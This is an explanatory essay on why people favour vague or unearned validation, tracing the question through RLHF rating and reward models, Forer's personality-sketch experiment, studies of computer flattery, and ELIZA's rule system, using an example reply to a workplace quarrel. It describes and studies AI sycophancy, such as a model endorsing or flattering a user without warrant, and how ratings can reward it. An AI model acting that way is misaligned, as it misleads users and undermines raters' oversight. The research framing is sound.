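# Why people trust validation that says little, and what this means for human oversight of AI

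## Validation with little content, and why ratings of it matter

Low-content validation is a reply that affirms a person but contains so little about their situation that the sender could give the same reply to almost anyone. "That sounds really hard" is a typical example. People say such things to each other every day. Chatbots produce them too, from ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned its users' statements back into questions, to the large language models behind today's assistants. These replies matter for AI because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of replies. If raters favour a reply because it is affirming, training can make a model more affirming without making it more useful.

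### Four replies to one message

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel at work. A colleague, Dana, presented figures the two had prepared together and left the user's name off the slides. The user then emailed the whole team and accused Dana of stealing the work. Dana has not spoken to the user since, and the user asks the chatbot what it thinks. The chatbot could reply in many ways, including the following four.

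| Reply | Wording | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "That sounds really painful. I can hear how upset you are." | Recognises the feeling and leaves open who was at fault |
| Endorsement | "You were right to speak up. You did nothing wrong." | Tells the user that the action was right |
| Flattery | "You have such integrity. Any team would be lucky to have you." | Praises the user on almost no evidence |
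| Specific advice in a warm tone | "I'm sorry, that must have stung. You had a fair complaint about the slides, but accusing Dana in front of the team made it harder for either of you to back down. I would write to Dana alone, apologise for the email and ask how you will share credit next time." | Recognises the feeling, supports the complaint, disagrees with the email and proposes a next step |

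In both everyday and clinical usage, "validation" can mean either acknowledgement or endorsement. Nicola, Correia and colleagues (2022), in *Defining pain-validation*, write that to validate a feeling or behaviour is to sanction it as worthy of social acceptance, which is close to endorsement. They also cite the psychologist Robert Leahy, for whom validation means acknowledging an experience and recognising it as reasonable. Acknowledgement can come without endorsement. With chronic pain, the subject of their paper, a doctor can believe a patient's account and say so, but decline to prescribe a drug or to certify the patient unfit for work.

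Therapists also expect more from validation than a stock phrase. *The who and what of validation*, an experimental paper on validation and emotion, describes the essence of validation as conveying that a person's responses make sense within their own life situation. A therapist has to know something about that situation first, whereas anyone could write "That sounds really painful" without knowing about Dana, the slides or the email.

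Research on human communication defines flattery as insincere praise that serves the flatterer's interests (*Alignment Without Understanding*, 2025). That definition fits a language model badly, because the model's praise results from how developers trained it, not from a calculation of gain. A more workable definition for a model is praise given without regard to whether the person deserves it. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates praise of a person from praise of a process or an outcome. "You have such integrity" is praise of the person, and an angry email to the team is little evidence for it. Praise for the figures might be accurate, provided the user had shown them to the model.

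Warmth is a matter of tone and can accompany any content. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two possible answers to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the stress a normal reaction, then suggests doing one quick practice run and choosing the one or two points the audience most needs to remember. Both answers give advice, but the warm one's is slightly easier to act on. Someone who prefers it may be responding to the tone, the advice or both, which makes it hard to separate their effects in any experiment that compares whole replies.

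Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the reply moves towards that cue, and the model gives up independent judgement in the process. Warmth, empathy or agreement alone is not sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) similarly count agreement as sycophantic when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

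The endorsement probably crosses that line, because the model has heard only one side of the dispute, and that side includes a public accusation. If the user had raised the matter with Dana privately, "you were right to speak up" might be true. The acknowledgement is harder to classify. It contains nothing false, but it doesn't mention the email, and a user who asked for an opinion may take the silence for approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading scheme has separate categories for omission and implicit validation, between a neutral reply and open agreement.

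Sycophantic agreement is easier to identify on factual questions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement when a model repeats a user's false claim, but only if the model answers correctly when the question is worded neutrally. A quarrel between colleagues has no reference answer to check against, so somebody has to judge whether the agreement was warranted.

### A test for low content

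A reply has little content if the sender could give it, word for word, to most other people. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) used a version of this test to evaluate Meena, a Google chatbot. Crowd workers judged first whether a reply made sense and then whether it was specific to the conversation. In response to "I love tennis", an enthusiastic answer about Roger Federer is specific, while "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations.

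The second question was necessary because a chatbot judged only on whether it makes sense can score well by being vague. To illustrate the problem, the Meena team created GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers labelled 70% of its replies sensible and none specific.

In the quarrel example, the acknowledgement, the endorsement and the flattery are all low in content, because each would also suit someone who had argued with a sister or walked out of a choir rehearsal, while the advice would not. But any kind of affirmation can be specific. For example, the acknowledgement "It must sting to see figures you checked yourself under someone else's name" fits few people.

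A reply can look specific by repeating the user's own words. "It sounds painful that Dana left your name off the slides" would make no sense to anyone else, but it tells the user only what they had just typed. Striking out whatever the user supplied and applying the test to the rest deals with most such cases. Judges will also differ over some replies because specificity comes in degrees. For example, "Talk to your colleague in private" suits many people who have quarrelled at work but hardly anyone else. In the Meena evaluations, agreement among crowd workers was 66% on specificity and 76% on whether a reply made sense.

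Someone who has just had bad news may want only a sign that another person has heard it, and validation with little content can give them that. It becomes a problem when a user needs information or a second opinion and gets this kind of validation instead.

### Liking, trust, engagement and judged quality

Studies of whether validation "works" measure several different things and often treat them as the same. Liking is how pleasant a person finds a reply or its source. Trust is a stated belief that the source is reliable or well-meaning. Engagement is observable behaviour, such as replying, pressing a like button, staying or coming back. Judged quality is a person's judgment of how good a reply is, usually given as a score or a choice between two replies.

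The user in the quarrel could respond differently on each of these. They might enjoy the flattery without believing it, or dislike the advice enough to end the chat but still think it the best of the four replies. They might also return the next evening for more sympathy, even after concluding that the chatbot has no useful information about offices.

For this reason, research on AI-assisted decisions separates trust from behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as an observable behaviour, namely whether a person adopts the system's advice. A person may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without ever assessing its advice, or may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. Under the definition they use, reliance is appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect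 advice and act on the difference, which a trust questionnaire does not measure. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat logs, by contrast, record what users say next but largely miss their private beliefs and later decisions.

Engagement is poor evidence of what people value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest would like a refill, while the guest is hoping that someone will move the bowl. In the paper's formal model of online platforms, a user has an impulsive self, which continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking self, which decides only when the impulse is absent. A longer session can mean that the user is getting more out of the platform or that the user is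 acting on impulse more often, and session length alone can't be used to tell which. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, draws a similar distinction. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value they get and not out of compulsion.

How good a reply seems depends on who is judging it. The recipient, the person the reply is addressed to, knows how it felt and may later learn whether it helped. An observer, who reads the exchange from outside, knows neither, but has less at stake and may notice sooner that the reply did not address the email. A rater, who scores or compares replies for training or evaluation, can be in either position. Evidence that recipients like an affirming reply therefore does not show that raters will choose it, and users may not trust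 a reply that raters prefer.

### How ratings steer a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the resulting model. In the standard version that Lambert describes, ratings affect the model in three steps.

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and a rater chooses between them. Records of these choices are called preference data.
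2. Developers use the preference data to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, and training adjusts it until the replies that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. The chatbot writes fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

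The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(rA−rB)))

Suppose the flattery scores 1.5 and the specific advice scores 1.0. The difference is 0.5, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) is about 0.62, so the reward model predicts that raters would choose the flattery in about 62 of 100 comparisons. Only the difference affects the prediction, so scores of 101.5 and 101.0 would give the same result, and equal scores always give 50%.

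Developers fit the scores by minimising a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.47 if the rater chose the flattery and 0.97 if the rater chose the advice. Over many comparisons, minimising the penalty brings the model's probabilities closer to how often raters made each choice. If raters picked the flattery 55 times in 100, the best-fitting difference between the two scores would be the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2.

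A reply that scores 1.5 is therefore not necessarily good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward model a proxy trained from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device. Lambert similarly points out that the chosen reply in the data is only better than the alternatives shown. If a rater has to choose between just the flattery and the endorsement, their choice is recorded as the preferred reply, and the data doesn't show that they would have preferred the advice to either.

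The rater's reasons usually disappear as well. Some rating forms ask how strongly a rater prefers one reply, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. The record is then the same whether a rater chose the warm answer to the panicking speaker for its practical suggestion or for its sympathy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such records as ground truth, since raters work under instructions and time pressure and reasonable raters disagree. Raters may also be judging replies to their own messages, and Lambert lists as an open question whether they should, given the risk of rewarding sycophancy.

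RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and similar tasks, developers can reward a model when an automatic check confirms the answer, and many teams use a language model instead of a human rater to judge responses. Neither method solves the problem of the quarrel, because no program can verify the advice about Dana, and an automated judge still needs criteria for what to reward. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a conference paper on language models and well-being, that rater comparisons work well where success is visible at once, as with working code, and less well where the answer that pleases now differs from the one that serves the person later. For example, the preference data don't include whether Dana and the user are on speaking terms a month later.

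Oversight is the work people do to check, correct or approve what an AI system does. Rating is one form of it, and it can correct a model only if raters can tell help from reassurance. This raises two questions. The first is whether raters prefer an affirming reply even when it contains no more information than the alternative. The size of any such preference matters as much as its existence, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the preference for validating replies in rating data to be weak and uneven. The second is whether developers can correct for it by changing who the raters are, what questions they answer or how their choices are turned into scores.

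## Laboratory studies of praise and acknowledgement

Psychologists were testing why people accept empty or unearned affirmation long before chatbots were trained on ratings. Their experiments suggest several explanations. People may think a statement that fits almost everyone describes them in particular. They may enjoy praise whether or not they earned it, and may keep liking someone whose compliments they have consciously dismissed. They may want a sign that somebody listened, in which case a specific reply should please them more than a stock phrase. They may also judge a compliment more kindly when they receive it than when they see someone else receive it.

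Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different corrections. Developers could ask raters to check whether a reply is generic. This would help if raters fail to notice, but not much if they enjoy praise that they know to be empty.

### Vague statements that seem personal

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) described the classic experiment on vague statements, which he ran in an introductory psychology class. He had 39 students fill in a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, ambitions and similar matters. A week later he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which came from an astrology book from a newsstand. One statement was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," and another was that the student was sociable at some times and reserved at others.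 The students sat two seats apart so that nobody could see a neighbour's copy.

The students first rated, from zero to five, how well the questionnaire revealed personality and how well the sketch described them. Then they marked each of the sketch's 13 statements as true, false or uncertain. Ratings of the sketch averaged about 4.3, and only five students gave it less than four. On average, students marked 10.2 statements as true. Thirty-eight of the 39 agreed that they were critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

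Students rated the sketch more generously than their answers about its individual statements justified. Sixteen gave it a perfect five, but when students judged the statements one by one a few minutes later, only two marked them all true. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but they did not tend to rate the questionnaire higher. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a two, yet gave the questionnaire a four. Forer concluded that once a sketch matches people's view of themselves to some minimum degree, they approve of the whole sketch and extend that approval to the test behind it.

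Forer used "personal validation" to mean checking a diagnosis by asking the client whether it is right, not comforting the client. He warned clinicians that a client's agreement is not evidence for a diagnosis that would fit anybody. The same problem arises when a chatbot user rates a reply to their own message. The user can confirm that the reply fits, but it may fit only because it would fit anybody.

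Forer gave all the students the vague sketch and had no comparison group, so his results show that people accept generic statements, not that they prefer them to specific ones. Later researchers filled part of this gap. They called the phenomenon the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews three decades of their work, most of it with university students.

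Dickson and Kelly argue that people who accept such statements aren't necessarily gullible. Most people are sometimes critical of themselves, so someone who agrees with a statement saying so is right, and usually has no other description to compare it with. The mistake is to then credit the test or the tester with insight. In several of the studies they review, people's faith in both increased after they received their personality sketch. A few truisms can therefore increase people's trust in a source as well as their agreement with what it says.

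Participants found a sketch more accurate when experimenters presented it as their individual result than when they called it generally true of people. Most replications showed the same effect, though a few showed only a trend. A chatbot's reply similarly implies that it applies to the individual, since it answers one person's message. In nearly every study, participants also accepted favourable sketches more than unfavourable ones. The apparent source of the sketch mattered less. In an experiment by Orpen and Jamotte with 29 people in each group, participants gave the same average rating, 3.48, whether they believed that a computer or a psychologist had analysed their answers.

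How people judge a vague sketch also depends on what researchers ask. Harris and Greene asked participants separately whether a sketch was accurate and whether it described them as individuals. Vague sketches scored higher on accuracy than genuine results from a personality inventory, but lower on individuality. Participants even rated a false profile, made by inverting the genuine scores, as more individual than the vague one. People can therefore recognise generic statements when asked, as crowd workers did when they labelled Meena's replies for specificity. Dickson and Kelly doubt that people do so unprompted, because people so often treat a sketch they find accurate as proof that the test works.

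Training in the subject helps too. Schroeder and Lesyk found that first-year psychology students could not tell a genuine profile from a vague one when judging how informative and useful each was. Clinical psychology students rated the genuine profile significantly higher on both. Clinicians' clients are rarely experts, and Dickson and Kelly point out that clients' praise may reward a clinician more for vague interpretations than for accurate and specific ones. A clinician who learned only from that praise would gradually become vaguer, and RLHF with untrained raters could have the same effect on a chatbot.

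### Praise that people know is unearned

Forer's sketch called the students insecure and doubtful about their decisions, so vague statements can win approval without much praise. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether praise can win approval when people know that it is meaningless. Forty-one people worked on a cooperative task with a computer, which gave each of them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. Those who received flattery knew that the computer's praise did not depend on what they had done.

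Compared with people who received generic feedback, the flattered participants felt better, reported performing better and thought more highly of the interaction and of the computer. They knew that the praise contained no information about their work, and the generic feedback contained none either. The most likely cause of the difference is the positive evaluation, which only the flattery contained.

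Participants responded to flattery much as they did to sincere praise, but the study was too small to show that the two are equally effective. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 14 people. At the 5% significance level, a standard comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The study could therefore have missed a sizeable advantage for sincere praise. The difference between flattery and generic feedback is better supported, but effects detected in small studies are likely to be overestimated.

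Lee (2008) extended the experiment with a trivia game in which participants knew that the computer might give wrong answers. One group received strictly factual feedback, and the other also received remarks praising their performance. This comparison is cleaner in one respect, because the feedback differed only in the praise. Lee reports findings consistent with Fogg and Nass's. Lee also examined whether the response to flattery depends on the participant's gender, the computer's apparent gender and whether the computer used synthetic speech or text with a cartoon character. An average across all these versions could hide large differences.

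Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person. Mishra (2006), in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, found an important difference. Between people, praise can backfire. A pupil praised for an easy sum may conclude that the teacher expects little of them, while one criticised for failing a hard sum may conclude that the teacher thought them capable of it. Mishra repeated an earlier experiment on this effect, with a computer instead of a person praising or criticising people after easy and hard tasks.

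The participants took the computer's feedback at "face value", whereas people had searched for hidden meanings in feedback from human evaluators. Mishra's later essay *AI's Honey Trap* adds that the participants preferred praise even for success on easy tasks. Mishra's experiment thus supports the claim that people enjoy praise from a computer, but not that they interpret it as they would a person's. A computer's praise may even have an advantage, because the recipient does not wonder what it implies about their ability.

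People may also be less suspicious of a computer's motives. They can discount compliments from a colleague who wants a favour, but the simple programs in these experiments had nothing to gain from flattery. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz also use an experiment with structured text conversations to challenge the view that people treat computers as they treat each other. Modern chatbots are far more fluent than the programs that Mishra and the others used, so these early experiments can't show whether chatbot users would look for intentions behind a compliment, as they would with a person, or still take it at face value.

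### Liking that survives disbelief

Fogg and Nass's participants liked the flattering computer despite knowing that its praise was empty. A possible explanation is dual-attitudes theory, in which a person can have both a considered attitude to something, which they report after reflection, and an implicit one, which is a spontaneous reaction. Chan and Sengupta applied this theory to flattery in 2010. They argued that people who recognise a compliment as insincere lower their stated opinion of the flatterer, but their first, favourable reaction remains and can still affect what they do.

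Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, cite that research as evidence that flattery works even when it is insincere. They also list reasons why people seldom look closely at the flattery they receive. Compliments are pleasant to hear, usually match people's good opinion of themselves, and make them feel obliged, so they may do a favour or give a good evaluation in return.

Forer's students show how people's considered opinions can change once they learn that they have been too generous. Many were embarrassed when he revealed the trick. Three weeks later, he told the class that he had erased the names from the rating sheets and asked them to recall their scores. Of the 16 students present who had given the sketch a five, eight remembered giving it a lower score. No student remembered giving a higher score than they actually had. Forer interpreted this as the students misremembering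 to protect their self-esteem. But his data cover only what the students reported, and they might have found another flattering horoscope just as appealing.

People can also be biased in their ratings without realizing it. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes experiments in which participants worked with a computer and then evaluated it. They gave more positive answers when the same computer asked the questions than when a different one did, just as people are kinder about a book when its author asks for their opinion. The computer displayed only plain text. The participants denied having been polite to it, and when asked, none said they had considered the programmer's feelings. If people can be polite to a machine without knowing it, raters' own reports are a poor test of whether flattery influenced them.

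Chan and Sengupta's account also implies that the format of a rating task matters. Raters who have a few seconds to choose between two replies may go by their spontaneous reaction. Having to explain the choice gives them more time to correct for that reaction, though they could also end up rationalising it.

### Generic and specific replies

Acknowledgement may please people simply because it shows that somebody listened. Klein, Moon and colleagues found in 1999 that frustrated people felt less bad after dealing with a computer that gave sincere, non-judgemental feedback. This suggests that acknowledgement can help without praise, but it doesn't show whether the acknowledgement has to address the specific problem.

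Listeners give both generic and specific responses. A nod or an "mhm" suits any story, while a wince as the speaker describes the car starting to skid suits only that moment. Chatbots can also give either kind. *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance* (Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bot that asks for the user's favourite film. The generic version answers "That sounds like a nice movie" whatever the user types. If the user types "Saving Private Ryan", the relevant version says it doesn't watch many war films.

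Specific replies make a chatbot seem more human than generic ones do. In an experiment on deception, Schuetzler, Grimes and colleagues (2014), in *Facilitating Natural Conversational Agent Interactions*, compared a bot that adapted its replies to what participants wrote with one that did not. The adaptive bot seemed much more human and engaging. In a follow-up series of studies by Schuetzler, Grimes and Giboney (2020), 450 participants talked to bots with different levels of conversational skill. They perceived the more skilled bots as more humanlike and more socially present, meaning they had a stronger sense of dealing with somebody.

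"Skill" in the 2020 studies had two parts, variety and tailoring. A bot can vary its stock phrases without using anything the user wrote. The researchers at first thought that a bot could not tailor its replies without also varying them, so they included no condition that separated the two. After a reviewer challenged this, they added a condition to the second study. The distinction matters for low-content validation because a language model rarely repeats itself word for word, even when its sympathy is generic, and a user may mistake the variety for attention.

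Specific replies can also have a drawback, because someone with something embarrassing to report may be franker with a program that replies "OK, thank you" to everything. In the 2018 experiment, participants answered questions about their health and drinking from several versions of a chatbot, in a face-to-face interview or in an online survey. The researchers had chosen drinking as the more sensitive topic after asking 138 students how comfortable they would be answering truthfully. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students averaged 5.16 for health and 4.67 for drinking. When the questions were sensitive, the bots with better conversational abilities drew more socially desirable answers, meaning ones that made the participant look better. The researchers had predicted this because a bot that seems to understand an answer may also seem to be judging it.

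Users also expect different things from a person and a machine. *Humanizing chatbots* (2019) reports that users expected more interactivity when they were told the agent was human. A stock phrase may therefore disappoint people more when they think a person wrote it. The study also found that highly interactive messages made up for the impersonal look of a bot with few humanlike visual features.

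These experiments make it unlikely that people want empty replies for their own sake. Bots seemed more human and more present when their replies were specific rather than generic. But a bot can seem human without seeming reliable, and none of these results shows that people trusted the specific bot more or judged its answers better. The bots also didn't offer unwelcome advice. A remark about war films doesn't criticize the user, whereas a specific reply about the email to Dana's team might tell the user that they made a mistake. Rating data often involve a choice between a pleasant generic reply and an uncomfortable specific one.

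### Recipients and observers

So far the raters have usually been the people who received the praise or the reply, but observers react differently. Rogers and colleagues ran seven main and six supplementary studies, with 4,612 participants in total, on leaders who grant favours to flatterers. Observers often concluded that such a leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They also thought the leader less competent and the organisation less fair.

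Rogers and colleagues' explanation is that recipients feel the pleasure of a compliment and observers do not. Without that pleasure, observers pay more attention to what the flatterer stands to gain. They also assume that a sensible leader would share their suspicion, so a leader who rewards the flatterer looks naive. The effect on perceived warmth was less consistent. Observers who did not know the leader could see the favour as generous, but those who knew the leader well were less likely to.

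But observers have biases too. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta (2013) ran four experiments in which people saw someone else receive a compliment. When the compliment seemed sincere, observers' considered attitudes could be positive, but they also had a negative implicit reaction. Chan and Sengupta attribute this reaction to envy, because observers spontaneously compare themselves with the person being praised. The envy could even lead observers to act in ways that benefited the flatterer. Observers may therefore dislike a compliment because they are envious, not because they have noticed that it is undeserved.

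This difference matters when developers decide who should rate a chatbot's replies. A user who reads "You have such integrity" enjoys the compliment and may feel some goodwill towards the chatbot, unlike a contractor who reads the same exchange. Users are therefore likely to rate flattery too highly. Outside raters may undervalue real comfort because they cannot tell whether a reply helped.

It is unclear how far the findings about observers apply to chatbots. Participants in Rogers and colleagues' studies judged leaders who had handed out favours, and they disapproved partly because the favours were unfair to everyone else. A chatbot user who enjoys a compliment harms no colleagues. Raters may also see no selfish motive in a language model, and they have little reason to envy an anonymous user. They could therefore be more tolerant of a chatbot's flattery than these studies suggest, which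 is one reason to measure the difference before relying on outside raters as a remedy.

Ratings also depend on who or what collects them. Reeves and Nass advise companies not to let a computer that has just demonstrated a product ask for opinions of it, and recommend a paper questionnaire or another computer instead. A chatbot that ends an answer with "Was this helpful?" does what they warn against. If a human interviewer has helped with the product, Reeves and Nass suggest showing people two products and asking about the differences, because people think less about being polite when they are comparing things. RLHF usually relies on such comparisons. They can reduce politeness towards the chatbot as a whole, but they don't remove the appeal of praise when only one of the two replies contains it.

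### Predictions that would tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one feature of a reply at a time. Researchers could collect real messages like the one about Dana, write several equally long replies to each, and make the changes below.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Vague statements seem personal | Show users that many other people received the same reply | Ratings of the reply and trust in the chatbot fall sharply |
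| Unearned praise pleases | Compare generic praise with an equally generic neutral reply, and tell users that neither depends on their message | Users still prefer the praise |
| Disbelief does not remove liking | Tell users that the praise is automatic, then collect both quick choices and considered ratings | Considered ratings fall, but quick choices still favour the praise |
| People want a sign of listening | Keep the tone equally positive and add details from the user's message, or from somebody else's | Details from the user's own message raise ratings, and details from another message lower them |
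| Recipients and observers differ | Ask users and outside raters to judge the same replies | Users rate affirming replies higher than outside raters do |

Telling users that a reply is generic is the most revealing of these changes, because two of the explanations predict different results. If a reply appeals to people because it seems to describe them, the appeal should largely disappear once they learn that everyone got the same one. Forer's class burst out laughing when he read the first statement aloud and every hand went up. If the appeal comes from the praise itself, much of it should remain, as it did for Fogg and Nass's participants. Both could happen in the same experiment, since users might give "You did nothing wrong" less weight as a judgement on the quarrel and still like hearing it.

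The details from somebody else's message are a check on the listening explanation, because concrete details can make a reply seem more thoughtful even when they have nothing to do with the user. If a sentence about an unrelated dispute over holiday dates raised ratings as much as one about the slides, users would be responding to detail in general rather than to having been heard.

Researchers need to word the replies as carefully as they choose the raters. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy in current language models as excessive agreement, flattery or validation. An experiment that varies all three together can measure their combined effect on users, but researchers would have to vary praise, agreement and acknowledgement separately to find out which of them raters reward.

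## ELIZA: how it worked and what measured studies found

ELIZA is the standard example of a computer program that won people over with nearly empty replies. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s. His paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the program's rules in enough detail for a reader to work out by hand why it gave a particular reply. Some users reacted as if it understood them, and the tendency to see more understanding in a computer's words than the program can have is now called the "ELIZA effect". The effect is famous mostly because of a few stories, which poorly match the results of later Turing tests and randomised trials of ELIZA.

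### How the program builds a reply

ELIZA is a general program for cutting up and rearranging text. Its replies come from a script, a separate list of keywords and rules that anyone can edit. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who let clients lead and often reflected their words back to them. Weizenbaum reports that the largest keyword list at the time had about 50 entries.

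1. **Cut the message down.** ELIZA reads from left to right and looks up each word in the keyword list. When it reaches a comma or full stop, it discards everything before that point if it has found no keyword yet, and everything after it if it has. It therefore never works on more than one phrase or sentence.
2. **Swap the pronouns.** On the same pass, "my" becomes "your", "me" and "I" become "you", and "you" becomes "I".
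3. **Pick a keyword.** Every keyword has a rank, and the highest-ranked one determines the reply, wherever it stands in the sentence. In DOCTOR, "computer" has rank 50, "my" has rank 2 and "I" has rank 0.
4. **Decompose the sentence.** Each keyword has a list of patterns, which ELIZA tries in order until one fits. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), for example, fits any text in which "you" comes before a final "me". Each 0 stands for any number of words. The pattern splits "It seems that you hate me" into four numbered parts, of which the third is "hate".
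5. **Reassemble it.** Each pattern has several reply templates, which combine fixed words with numbered parts of the sentence. "What makes you think I 3 you" becomes "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA works through a pattern's templates in turn before it reuses one, so it seldom repeats itself.
6. **Fall back on something else.** If the message contains no keyword, ELIZA gives a stock remark or returns to something the user said earlier.

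Weizenbaum used keyword ranking to build a little psychology into the script. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the first keyword is "I", which would produce a flat reply such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about "everybody" usually have somebody particular in mind, so he ranked that word above "I", and ELIZA asks who the user is thinking of.

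### One exchange, rule by rule

The 1966 paper includes a sample conversation in which the user says, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The script turns this into a reply without any information about what a boyfriend is.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut at the comma, since "Well" is not a keyword | my boyfriend made me come here |
| Swap the pronouns | your boyfriend made you come here |
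| Pick the keyword | "my", rank 2 |
| Try the first pattern, which needs a family word such as "mother" | No match, because "boyfriend" is not on the list |
| Try the second pattern, which accepts anything after "your" | Third part: boyfriend made you come here |
| Apply the template "Your 3" | Your boyfriend made you come here |

The user then says of the boyfriend, "He says I'm depressed much of the time." A special rule for "I'm" drops "He says" and changes the rest to "you are depressed much of the time". One of the patterns for "I" matches "you are" followed at any distance by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". The first reply template for this pattern is "I am sorry to hear you are" plus the matched word.

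The reply, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", is the only expression of sympathy in the printed conversation. It treats the boyfriend's opinion as a fact, though the user then agrees with him. The same rule would produce "I am sorry to hear you are unhappy" in response to "I am not unhappy", and "I am sorry to hear you are sick" in response to "I am sick of being polite". Apart from the word taken from the user, the reply would suit anyone with a complaint.

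ELIZA's most impressive reply comes at the end, when the user types only "Bullies". Because that isn't a keyword, the program uses a reply it stored earlier. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, ELIZA also uses one of four templates to create a second reply and saves it for later. In this case, it had inserted the remark about the boyfriend into a template that begins "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your". ELIZA uses stored replies in the order it saved them, and this one was the oldest, but it reads like a therapist's insight connecting bullies with a boyfriend who gives orders. With nothing stored, ELIZA would have used one of four stock remarks, such as "Please go on" or "What does that suggest to you".

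The script can also misfire badly. Suppose the user who quarrelled with Dana typed, "My colleague left my name off the slides." The word "name" has rank 15 and outranks "my", so DOCTOR would reply, "I am not interested in names."

ELIZA's replies have little content, but few of them validate the user. Of the 15 replies in the printed conversation, 11 are questions, two repeat the user's words, one asks to hear more about the user's family and one expresses sympathy. None praises the user or says that the user is right. At most, they acknowledge that the user has said something. Some of the script's other replies are curt, including "You are being a bit negative" and "Can't you be more positive".

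The printed conversation is a fair sample of what the rules produce, though the user's messages suit the script well. In 2021 the programmer Jeff Shrager and an MIT archivist found the original code among Weizenbaum's papers, along with many conversations that Weizenbaum had edited by hand. Lane, Hay and colleagues got the code running again in December 2024 on a simulated 1960s computer (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). With the published script, the program reproduced the printed conversation except in two places, where the recovered version lacked features that the 1966 paper describes. It also crashed when a user typed a number.

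Hardly anyone had used that original for half a century. Lane and colleagues explain that academics usually knew ELIZA through a copy in the programming language Lisp, while hobbyists knew a descendant of a short BASIC version that a magazine printed in 1977. The experiments below also used modern versions, so they test the DOCTOR approach and not Weizenbaum's exact program.

### Why a therapist can get away with it

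Many of these replies would be useless in another setting. A bank customer who typed "My card was declined" would get the reply "Your card was declined." The same kind of echo from a therapist sounds like an invitation to continue.

Weizenbaum chose the role of a psychiatrist because a psychiatric interview is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one person can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. In a later interview quoted by Lane and colleagues, Weizenbaum made the same point about a psychiatrist who asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco.

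On this account, the user supplies most of the understanding. Users credit their conversational partner with background knowledge, insight and the ability to reason, which preserves their sense of being heard. This impression lasts as long as they can reconcile the replies with it. An odd reply may even improve it, because the user invents a clever reason for the oddity. Eventually the excuses become too elaborate to sustain it. Weizenbaum also noted that ELIZA performed best when users had first been told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. The instruction therefore contributed to the effect, much as a vague personality sketch convinces more people when an experimenter tells them it is their own result.

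In the role of a therapist, ELIZA can get by without knowledge only while the user wants to talk. Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that how much understanding a conversation requires depends on its purpose. "Please go on" may be enough for someone who wants to vent about the quarrel with Dana, but it doesn't help someone who is deciding whether to apologise.

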